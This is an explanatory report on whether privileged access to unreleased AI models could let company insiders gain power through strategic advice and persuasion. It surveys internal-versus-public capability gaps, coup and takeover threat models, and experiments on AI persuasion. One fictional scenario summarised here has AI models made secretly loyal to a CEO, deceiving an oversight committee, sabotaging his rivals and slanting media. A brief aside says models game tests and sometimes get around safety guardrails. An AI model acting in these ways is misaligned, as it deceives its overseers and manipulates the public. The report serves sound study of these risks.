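# Privately held AI strategic advice and persuasion as sources of insider influence

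## What do insiders at an AI company have that others lack?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models use them in-house before selling them, and never sell some of them. Staff mostly use these private models for software and research, but they can also use them to estimate how a vote will go, find an argument that might persuade an undecided colleague, or work out what a competitor would accept in a deal. Some writers on AI governance worry that having this help when others lack it could let a handful of people get their way against the boards, rivals and governments that would normally check them. A few worry that it could even help them seize power. How seriously to take these worries depends a good deal on how far ahead the private models are, and in which skills.

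### Frontier models, and why companies use them before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best that anyone has built so far. The current ones are language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Developers begin by training a network to predict vast amounts of text. Then comes post-training, which is further training of the finished language model toward a particular behavior: following instructions, writing code or, if the developer wants it, being persuasive. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests, as the Axios reporter Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. What the developer chooses to test therefore matters a lot. (Capable models also learn to game the tests, sometimes by getting around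 safety guardrails when cheating scores higher.)

A scaffold is software around a model that makes it search, plan, use tools and combine several answers. Scaffolds have become large. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, its best publicly sold technical model, describes engineering jobs that run for days while the model coordinates hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Outsiders can build scaffolds too, and at $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), a company board or a ministry can afford to run them. But outsiders cannot post-train Anthropic's model however they like or switch off its safeguards, while people inside the company are in a position to do both.

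AI companies use models internally before releasing them partly because release takes a lot of work. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists the tasks involved: building filters against misuse, designing the product, securing the cloud partners' systems, dealing with lawyers and the press, and training the model further in everyday skills that a research team doesn't need. Some models are never meant for release, such as the exploratory versions that Anthropic told the news site Axios it routinely trains for its own research (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

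For a long time, safety policy paid little attention to AI models before their public release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected early. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that internal use carries its own risks of misuse, and that developers should stop treating a model as safe merely because they have not released it.

### How large is the gap?

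The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated April 7, presented it as the company's most capable model to date. Anthropic limited access to Project Glasswing, a consortium that was to harden important software against attack. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the members, along with more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic restricted the model because it was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in code. But Mythos was a general-purpose model, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The restriction therefore also kept private whatever ability it had as a strategist or a writer of persuasive letters, even though that ability was not the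 reason for it.

The public got a model of the same class on June 9, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). If Fable 5's safeguards flag a question, an older model answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The current versions are still split this way, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites security and biomedical research organizations to apply for Mythos.

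At least since June, Anthropic's Mythos model has probably been little better than its Fable model at strategic advice and persuasion. The safeguards that Anthropic describes for Fable 5.2 concern cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, so someone who asks Fable for help with a negotiation should get much the same help as someone who asks Mythos. The company's comparison table gives scores for both models on only one test, of scientific research, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

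A more important gap is between the models a company sells and those it keeps internal. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it called Model 2. Axios reported that staff were using it heavily for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company as calling Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", without the kind of jump that had separated Mythos Preview from its predecessor. Anthropic added that it was less sure of its assessment than in the past, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

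In late November, Mills reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither reply addressed the size of the reported gap between internal and public models.

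"Somewhat more capable" and "far more powerful" are hard to reconcile, but the two accounts are three months apart and come from different sources. The first is a company's description of one model in a formal report, and the second comes from worried employees talking to a journalist about several models. Some hard evidence supports the employees' account. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

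OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model in August after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later it said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Governments also cause delays. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 note, mentions American export controls on Fable and government limits on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and warns that such well-meant delays widen the gap between internal and public AI.

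METR came closest to measuring from outside what insiders have that others lack. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using internal performance data and about 15 employee interviews, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions also leave a director or an official with no way of knowing what AI the insider they are dealing with has been consulting.

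One surviving chart gives a rough measure of the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. It places them on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a blog post of November 2026, Brinton compared the best internal and best public model for each day from late February to late September and found an average gap of about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable. A point on this index is hard to interpret, so the dates are more informative. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, and it shows an early Mythos in late February. The public got a model of that class on June 9, about three and a half months later.

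Even if the lag between internal use and public release stays the same length, it may give insiders a larger advantage. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, though the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one reads the benchmarks. If the pace has doubled, a model three months ahead is now as far in front as one six months ahead used to be. Patel also expects the lag to lengthen, because releasing a model slows down a company that is racing to build the next one, and because each stronger product may bring more public hostility. He proposes barring developers from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. One benefit he claims for this is less concentration of power inside the leading company.

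Anthropic has adopted a milder rule, described in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), under which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. As described, the rule restricts only the model's use in building AI, so an executive could still get its advice on a boardroom fight on the first day.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, code, science and security, so it's a poor guide to how far the private models are ahead in persuasion or political judgment. There is some reason to expect a smaller lead there, because an internal research model may have missed the post-training in everyday skills that Patel mentions. Public models' relative strengths also vary by task, which a single capability score hides. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 is well ahead of the company's cheaper Opus 5.5 on a test of difficult computer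 use for scientific research, 74.6% to 58.7%, but Opus rates slightly higher in head-to-head comparisons on one test of office work. A developer that post-trained a private model for persuasion could gain a lead in that skill that these results don't measure.

### Insiders, edges and persuasion

Here, an *insider* is an executive, employee or controlling official of an AI developer who can use models that outsiders cannot. "Controlling official" covers cases where a government runs a developer or directs its work. The *private edge* is the gap in a given skill between the best model an insider can use and the best model the other side can use. It may be wide in coding and close to zero in negotiation. A director who never opens the public model on her laptop is also at a disadvantage, but that isn't part of the private edge, because she has access to the model and can quickly start using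 it.

*Superhuman* means better than the best human specialists at a stated task. A superhuman model gives nobody a private advantage if everybody can buy it. A private model that only matches a good lobbyist may still give its owner a useful advantage if the other side has nothing comparable.

*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, truthfully or not. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving a person or bypassing their judgment. An honest forecast of next year's revenue can persuade a director without manipulating her. Showing her a chart drawn to hide the bad quarter is manipulation, and so is pressing her for an answer at midnight because she is known to give in when tired. In practice it is often hard to tell whether persuasion is manipulative, since even an honest advocate chooses what to mention first.

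Bribery, threats and impersonation are other ways to get someone to agree, and should be distinguished from these. A bribe offers the target a private benefit for complying, and a threat attaches a penalty to refusing. Both involve communication, but the target complies because of the payment or penalty, so a poor writer with enough money can still succeed. Impersonation, such as a faked call from the board's chair, uses someone else's authority. It is a kind of deception and so overlaps with manipulation, but it depends more on the quality of the forgery than on the argument. AI can help with all three, but none of them is evidence that a model argues well.

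### A board of nine

In a hypothetical case, the chief executive of an AI developer wants her nine-member board to approve a restructuring that would make her harder to dismiss. She and two other directors support the plan, and the remaining six oppose it. Approval takes five votes, so she has to persuade two of the six to vote for it, and abstentions would not help. She can use the company's newest internal model, while her opponents can use only models sold to the public.

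She might use the model only as an adviser. It could estimate how firmly each of the six is opposed, propose an order in which to see them, or recommend holding the vote after the spring results. It could also predict that the plan will fail unless she drops a clause, which may be its most valuable advice. These tasks require forecasting and strategy. The directors would have nothing to detect, because they would see only a well-prepared chief executive.

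She could also use the model to communicate with the directors, either by having it draft letters that she signs or by giving them an assistant that answers their questions about the plan. Here the model's persuasiveness matters, and so does *tailoring*, fitting a message to what the sender knows about a particular person. This use leaves traces, because directors can keep the letters, compare them and show them to a lawyer.

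Bargaining differs because it can change the plan as well as the vote. Suppose one opposing director would vote yes in exchange for an independent chair. The model could choose an opening offer, judge what she would settle for, and trade proposals with her within limits the chief executive has set. The director may get something she wanted from such a deal, though a concession that took the form of a personal payment to her would be a bribe.

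Boards are only one possible target, though they are unusually well placed to resist. Directors can vote no, delay the decision, hire their own advisers, ask for access to the same model, or dismiss the chief executive before she becomes harder to dismiss. A rival company has no obligation to listen to the insider, and it can turn down a merger or a contract and keep competing. A regulator can withhold an approval or open an investigation, but only within its legal powers.

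Legislators can refuse to pass a bill, but that power is little protection against an insider who wants no law, and she may need only a few well-placed members to block one. Voters can reject a candidate or ballot measure on a fixed date, and most of them will never talk to the insider. A message that moves opinion by a point or two could decide a close election without changing any director's mind, whereas swaying a board might only require understanding two people very well.

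## How could private advice and persuasion turn into power?

Winning over two directors would protect one chief executive's job. Some writers think the same kind of AI help, used to persuade enough people for long enough, could give an insider control of a government.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers", skills that could each give a sufficiently capable AI a great deal of power. Two of them, which no AI had at the time, are relevant here. "Strategizing" meant planning and forecasting well enough to reach distant goals against intelligent opposition. "Social manipulation" meant modeling people's psychology and persuading them, for example to get a state to adopt some policy. Bostrom was mainly worried about an AI with goals of its own, which might start out cut off from the world and have to talk somebody into letting it out. A human insider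 has a much easier start, because he already runs a company or an agency, can sign contracts and appoint people, and only needs the AI to be a very good adviser.

### The exclusive-access argument

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how humans could use AI to seize power. Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published the report. Much of it is about loyalty. Institutions might come to depend on AI workers that obey only the person at the top, or on AI that secretly serves someone else. The report also describes a danger that doesn't require disloyal AI, which it calls exclusive access. A few people could have access to AI with skills in weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion that nobody else can match.

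The argument about strategy and persuasion depends on four conditions. AI must become better than the best human experts at these skills. Access to it must be limited to a few people. Those people must be able to use the skills to change others' decisions, and their opponents must be unable to match the AI or notice what is happening.

Forethought assumes AI systems that outdo top experts for the same amount of computing, which it described as far beyond the models of 2025. By 2030 a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies, each working around the clock and doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. An insider could put a thousand copies to work on every member of a legislature. Forethought is less sure about politics than about computing. In an appendix, it says it isn't clear how much of an advantage AI will have over people in campaigning, deal-making and strategy,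 but it recommends precautions because the danger seems likely enough to justify them.

Forethought expects fewer companies, and fewer people within each company, to have access to frontier AI. Rising costs may leave fewer companies at the frontier, a company whose AI speeds up its own research may get far ahead of the others, and a government may merge the projects for security. Inside a company, managers will restrict the more dangerous models, and AI will replace many of the researchers who now need to use them. A chief executive could still demand unmonitored access, perhaps citing productivity, and a head of state could cite national security.

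By late 2026, access to frontier models was not very concentrated. Several companies were still building them, and Anthropic's Model 2 was open to its staff, not just to one executive. But the lag before public release and the talk of keeping future models in-house both fit the argument that private access could turn into power.

How skill at advice and persuasion would turn into power has been explained in too little detail. Forethought notes that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010 without AI, and that elected leaders can also dismantle the checks on their power from within. Private AI could help such a leader win elections by large margins, choose allies, find legal loopholes, and weaken safeguards one at a time, with a plausible excuse for each. It could also help make a coup look certain to succeed, which discourages people from resisting. In one of Forethought's examples,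 officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military relies on and have it tell everyone that a coup already has broad support.

In another illustration, a head of state wins landslides with perfectly targeted messages. He also monitors the population, takes selected opponents to court, and stages a cyberattack and blames it on another country to claim emergency powers. Persuasion is only one of his methods, and he is already head of state when the scenario begins.

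A more general doubt is whether intelligence brings power at all. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that the world's most powerful people are not its smartest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, answers that powerful people hire smart ones. An insider using a private model would be doing much the same, but this answer also suggests that good advice mostly multiplies power that someone already has.

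Forethought accepts that if everyone had equally good AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others would keep it in check. An insider therefore needs opponents who lack comparable help, and who preferably don't know what the insider's AI can do. When Forethought's report came out, no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of their internal models. Misuse is also hard to recognize from the inside, because help with lobbying is legal and a worrying pattern might appear only across many separate conversations.

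Forethought mainly recommends sharing these skills with the public wherever possible. Where it isn't possible, it says a company should give its board, many of its employees, outside auditors and legislators from several parties the same access as its chief executive, or at least let them read the logs. It also wants companies to train their AI not to help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. A model trained this way should refuse to help the chief executive who wants her board of nine to make her harder to dismiss, provided it recognizes the purpose of the restructuring.

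An insider who wants control of something smaller than a country, such as a company, can succeed with a much smaller lead in AI advice and persuasion. In a boardroom fight, that lead has to last only until the vote. But the insider also gains less power, and the courts, shareholders and legislature could still challenge the result afterward.

### A chief executive and an oversight committee

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story Alex Kastner based on the argument. It uses the timeline of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI becomes vastly better than people within a few years.

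In a fictional scenario set in July 2027, the head of the AI company OpenBrain fears that the government is about to nationalize his company or regulate it out of existence. He has a private model that never refuses a request, and he already uses it to talk through company policy. He asks it about making OpenBrain's AI secretly loyal to himself. The more they discuss the idea, the more convinced he becomes that it would work, and in August he gives the order. From then on, each new model serves him while appearing to follow the company's rules.

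The President then creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives. It makes decisions by vote, and the chief executive loses his special access. Several members consider grabbing more power, but Agent-4, the company's newest model, talks them out of it by pointing out and exaggerating the risks. Its successor, Agent-5, joins the committee in lobbying the government to merge all American computing for advanced AI into a single project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The heads of rival companies are suspicious and insist on an audit. It finds nothing, and officials attribute the rivals' continuing complaints to envy.

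By late 2028, Agent-5 is writing the chief executive's speeches and telling him what to post. It does the same for everyone else, but it does better work for him and his allies and quietly sabotages his rivals at important moments. It also tilts social media in his favor. A politician close to him wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser, and he gradually replaces the other advisers with loyalists. The President keeps the title, but foreign diplomats settle matters with the chief executive first.

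Exclusive access matters mostly at the start of the scenario. Later, everyone consults the same model, and the chief executive's advantage is that it secretly works for him. The committee members listen to Agent-4 because they believe it is on their side, whereas a director who gets a letter from her chief executive knows who sent it. The scenario is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a private model would be when people know whose it is. It is realistic, though, in showing officials taking advice from AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a survey of government employees in which 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

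Like the committee, the chief executive can't inspect his adviser's goals. Kastner points out that an AI that was using him and meant to turn on him later would look the same from the outside as a loyal one. That may deter some people from trying.

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over. For someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50% likely, the overall chance would be 1% to 10%. The group's figures would be higher if they also counted small groups of conspirators. These estimates are guesses, and they cover every route to dictatorship, including military ones, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from advice and persuasion.

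The story also assumes that developers have learned to give AI the goals they want, that nobody can reliably check which goals it has, and that one company has a commanding lead and a power-hungry head. Kastner admits some tension between the first two assumptions, and thinks a government that took the danger seriously should be able to prevent this kind of takeover.

### How much difference can subtle influence make?

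Readers soon questioned the political half of the scenario. One doubted that slightly sabotaging opponents and slightly slanting the media could raise the chief executive's odds of success more than about tenfold. This reader argued that TikTok could have slanted its feed in much the same way a few years ago, but probably never could have put a candidate friendly to the Chinese Communist Party in power. The reader also argued that anything strong enough to shift the balance of power by a lot would be obvious to the people who were losing.

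The effect of a tenfold increase in the odds depends on the starting point. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 10 to 99, which is 10 chances in 109, or about 9.2%.

| Chance without the help | Odds | Ten times the odds | Chance with the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 10 to 999 | 1.0% |
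| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 9.2% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 52.6% |

The same help leaves a very unlikely outcome unlikely but turns a 10% chance into slightly better than even. The sceptical reader thought that an AI company's odds of achieving world dictatorship without secretly loyal AI were so small that multiplying them by ten would still leave them low, and that a 10% chance would be alarming enough already. A chief executive with a smaller goal, such as getting a restructuring approved or a bill dropped, may well have a 10% chance or more before any AI gets involved. Another reader thought that the 2023 fight over OpenAI's leadership, in which the board dismissed the chief executive and he returned within days, could have gone differently.

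The reader who proposed the factor of ten called it a low-confidence guess, and it assumed an AI only somewhat better than people at politics. After others pointed out that *AI 2027* rates Agent-5 as "wildly superhuman" at politics, the same reader agreed that the plan would more likely than not work with such an AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good the AI gets at politics.

Another objection concerned how AI would persuade individuals. There is plenty of research on nudging large groups of people, but the objector knew of no evidence that AI could get one particular person to do one particular thing, except perhaps by learning enough about that person to blackmail them. The scenario depends on swaying individuals at several points, because each ambitious member of the Oversight Committee has to back down and the President has to sign the order that sidelines the rival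 companies.

One of the scenario's defenders replied that Agent-5 wouldn't need to be vastly better than people, because it is a collective of millions. A million humanoid robots that were expert fighters could probably defeat the US Army, while a single robot would have to be an astonishing fighter to do it. The scenario's author tentatively agreed that an AI at the level of the best human politicians would have a good chance if it also knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them.

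The comparison with robots has limits. A thousand soldiers can attack the same position, but a thousand copies of a model can't usefully send one director a thousand letters, because she will probably read only a few. Extra copies help more with preparation, and with trying to persuade many people at once without making them contradictory promises.

Finding out what everyone wants is harder with a private model. Agent-5 has this information because everyone confides in it, which is possible only because everyone has access to it. An insider whose model is private would have no such conversations to draw on. He would have to rely on public records and what he and his colleagues already know, unless he was willing to raid customers' chats with the company's public model.

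### Are the best people already near the limit?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will far outperform experts at these skills. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that few real-world mental tasks are like chess, where severe human limitations allowed computers to far surpass the best players. Much of what happens in the world depends on chance, so even an ideal forecaster would often be wrong. They call this unavoidable inaccuracy "irreducible error" and think that trained people are already close to that limit in both forecasting and persuasion.

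They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

A model that forecasts better than the average member of the public doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they compare AI with trained people, and above all with a well-equipped team. A model that changes what people say they believe doesn't refute them either. They complained that in some tests of AI persuasion the subjects had nothing to lose by being persuaded, and that in others they had very little to lose, such as a £20 bonus given up to charity, which plenty of people would do anyway. However, they set no deadline and didn't say how big a lead would count as "meaningfully"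 better, so a narrow win for AI wouldn't settle the dispute.

A reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil suggested another reason for doubt. People whose goals conflict with a persuader's will work out what is getting in their way and adjust, so the persuader always faces changing opposition. That seems right about a hostile board, though an AI can adjust too.

The AI Futures Project answered that there is no reason to put the limit on forecasting or charisma at the human level. In 1980, someone might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. In 2010, they might have thought the same of individual superforecasters, people with a record of being among the most accurate in tournaments. Teams and better tools have since raised the standard again. Likewise, a person who had never left their village might not have imagined anyone as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald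 Reagan. These examples show that people have set the limit too low before, but not how much room is left, and the group concedes that in forecasting it may not be much. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says the answer should be clear in a year or two, when AI will either have leveled off around the best humans or gone far beyond them.

According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, events are already falsifying both predictions, but most of its evidence supports weaker claims. On forecasting, it cites models that outperformed the median member of the public but still trailed superforecasters. On persuasion, it cites an experiment measuring opinions, in which GPT-4 won most debates against people when it had personal details about them. It also mentions suicides linked to chatbots. These deaths are terrible, but the cases don't compare chatbots with trained human persuaders.

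Results among the best forecasters cast more doubt on the forecasting prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a few leading human superforecasters are no longer confident that they can beat the best AI. A tie would not disprove the prediction, but it would still help an insider, who could have the equal of a first-rate forecasting team working on every decision. The argument about a million copies of a merely expert AI also doesn't require AI to surpass the best humans.

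An insider also doesn't usually need people to act against their own interests. A director may lose nothing by voting for a restructuring, and a legislator who lets a bill die may please some donors. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right about persuasion, the chief executive might still get the two votes she needs.

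## Can AI out-persuade skilled people?

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI persuasion depend on how AI compares with trained people, which few experiments had tested. Most had compared AI with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, or with prewritten messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

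### A contest with champions

The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. These covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants. The team preregistered all four, meaning it filed its plans before collecting data.

The first three experiments were about British policy. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten policy statements on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who tried to raise that rating, then rated the statement again. Software randomly matched participants with an AI or a human persuader, and nobody told them which. The typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. A persuader's effect, or percentage-point shift, is the difference in average agreement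 between the people who talked to that persuader and the control group.

The AI persuaders were publicly available models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade by giving information. They faced four groups of people: ordinary crowd workers, skilled amateurs, competitive debaters and professional canvassers. To find the amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 contestants and invited roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy statements, picking the ones they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

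| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

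The best four in each of the three skilled groups also won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus of about £8 per conversation, which increased as their results got closer to the AI's.

AI beat every group by a clear margin and won on each of the ten issues. Its lead hardly depended on whether the human persuader relied on facts, stories or careful listening. Among participants who started out opposed to a statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately, in case the averages hid a few exceptional persuaders. The most persuasive individual, a debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average in the same experiments. Commercially available AI was therefore already superhuman at changing a stranger's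 stated opinion in a typed conversation.

### Why did the debaters lose?

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practice against the AI that had out-persuaded them and read its instructions. They could see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point in their place. Afterward, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily have been chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

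Handicapping the AI worked much better. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made one version of the AI roughly match the debaters' message length and response time, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

The AI apparently won because it could say much more in the same time, not because it found cleverer arguments or showed more sympathy. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the champions were as good as the AI when it was held to a human pace. But an AI doesn't usually have to write at a human pace. The result at a human pace matters more where people can prepare too. In the experiments, nobody could paste in text or start typing before their partner had replied, whereas a lobbyist can spend a month on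 a forty-page brief, and her typing speed has little effect on its quality.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the important quantity is the number of checkable claims, meaning statements someone could look up and find true or false. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 combinations of persuader and experiment, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims was a better predictor than the number of words. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference in persuasive effect between people and AI.

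The participants' own ratings also fit this explanation. When the AI had to be brief, participants rated its arguments and their own learning each about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that AI won. A correlation across 13 averages tends to look stronger than one across thousands of individuals, and the researchers never varied the number of claims by itself. The handicap also changed the length and speed of the messages. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies that the debaters went from about three claims to between four and five. Yet they then tied with an AI that made twelve. Either the debaters' claims were individually more convincing, or something besides the number of claims was helping them.

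It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

The researchers used software to extract the persuaders' claims and check them against the web, and found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were wrong (the correlation was 0.05), and they felt they had learned just as much from the false claims. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Honest persuaders therefore had no advantage in these conversations, though that might change if the audience had time and professional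 help to check the claims.

### Donations, and ten months later

People give up little by changing an opinion, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

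This is a real choice with real money, which matters because earlier research had found that a conversation's effect on opinions is a poor predictor of its effect on actions. But Narayanan and Kapoor would probably still find the stakes too low, since they thought even a £20 bonus too small a sacrifice. Nobody in these experiments had to do anything that seriously harmed their own interests.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. The 2,782 people who answered from the three policy experiments had held their conversations five to ten months earlier, with a median of ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero, which left AI ahead by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect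 on a new donation decision. The follow-up was not preregistered, but its main result does not make AI look especially persuasive, so there is little reason to suspect that the researchers set out to find it.

Losing six-sevenths of the effect matters a great deal to someone who wants lasting public support, but much less to an insider who needs a decision approved within days. The participants also had only one conversation on most issues, and no one has shown whether weekly conversations with an AI would sustain or increase the effect.

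### What makes one model more persuasive than another?

Every model in the contest was public, so the results show how far AI is ahead of people, but not how far a private model might be ahead of a public one. The most useful evidence on the gap between models comes from a larger set of experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, with the same kind of ratings before and after. By comparing models and instructions, they could estimate how much each of four factors contributed to persuasion.

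One was scale, the amount of computing used to train a model. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. If that trend continued, a private model trained with ten times as much computing as the best public models of the time would achieve about 12.2 points instead of 10.6. That estimate may be too high, because the researchers found no reliable link between scale and persuasion among the models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

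Model size had seemed to matter even less for single messages than for conversations. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both every time has little left to gain from either.

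Post-training made more difference. The *Science* researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to work best. This added 2.32 points to open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, but only 0.63 points to commercial models that were already good. Training a model to imitate the most successful conversations did not reliably help.

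The largest difference in persuasiveness linked to post-training was between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company can make a model noticeably more persuasive without making it larger.

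Outsiders can do some of this themselves. The preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reports that the reward model raised a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models can become as persuasive as "massive, proprietary AI systems". His claim holds for the August 2024 GPT-4o but not for the newer version, which reached 11.8 points.

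Instructions mattered about as much as the reward model, and they are free. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some methods that psychologists recommend did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (using sympathetic conversation about personal experience). The researchers warn that these methods might work better for people than for AI.

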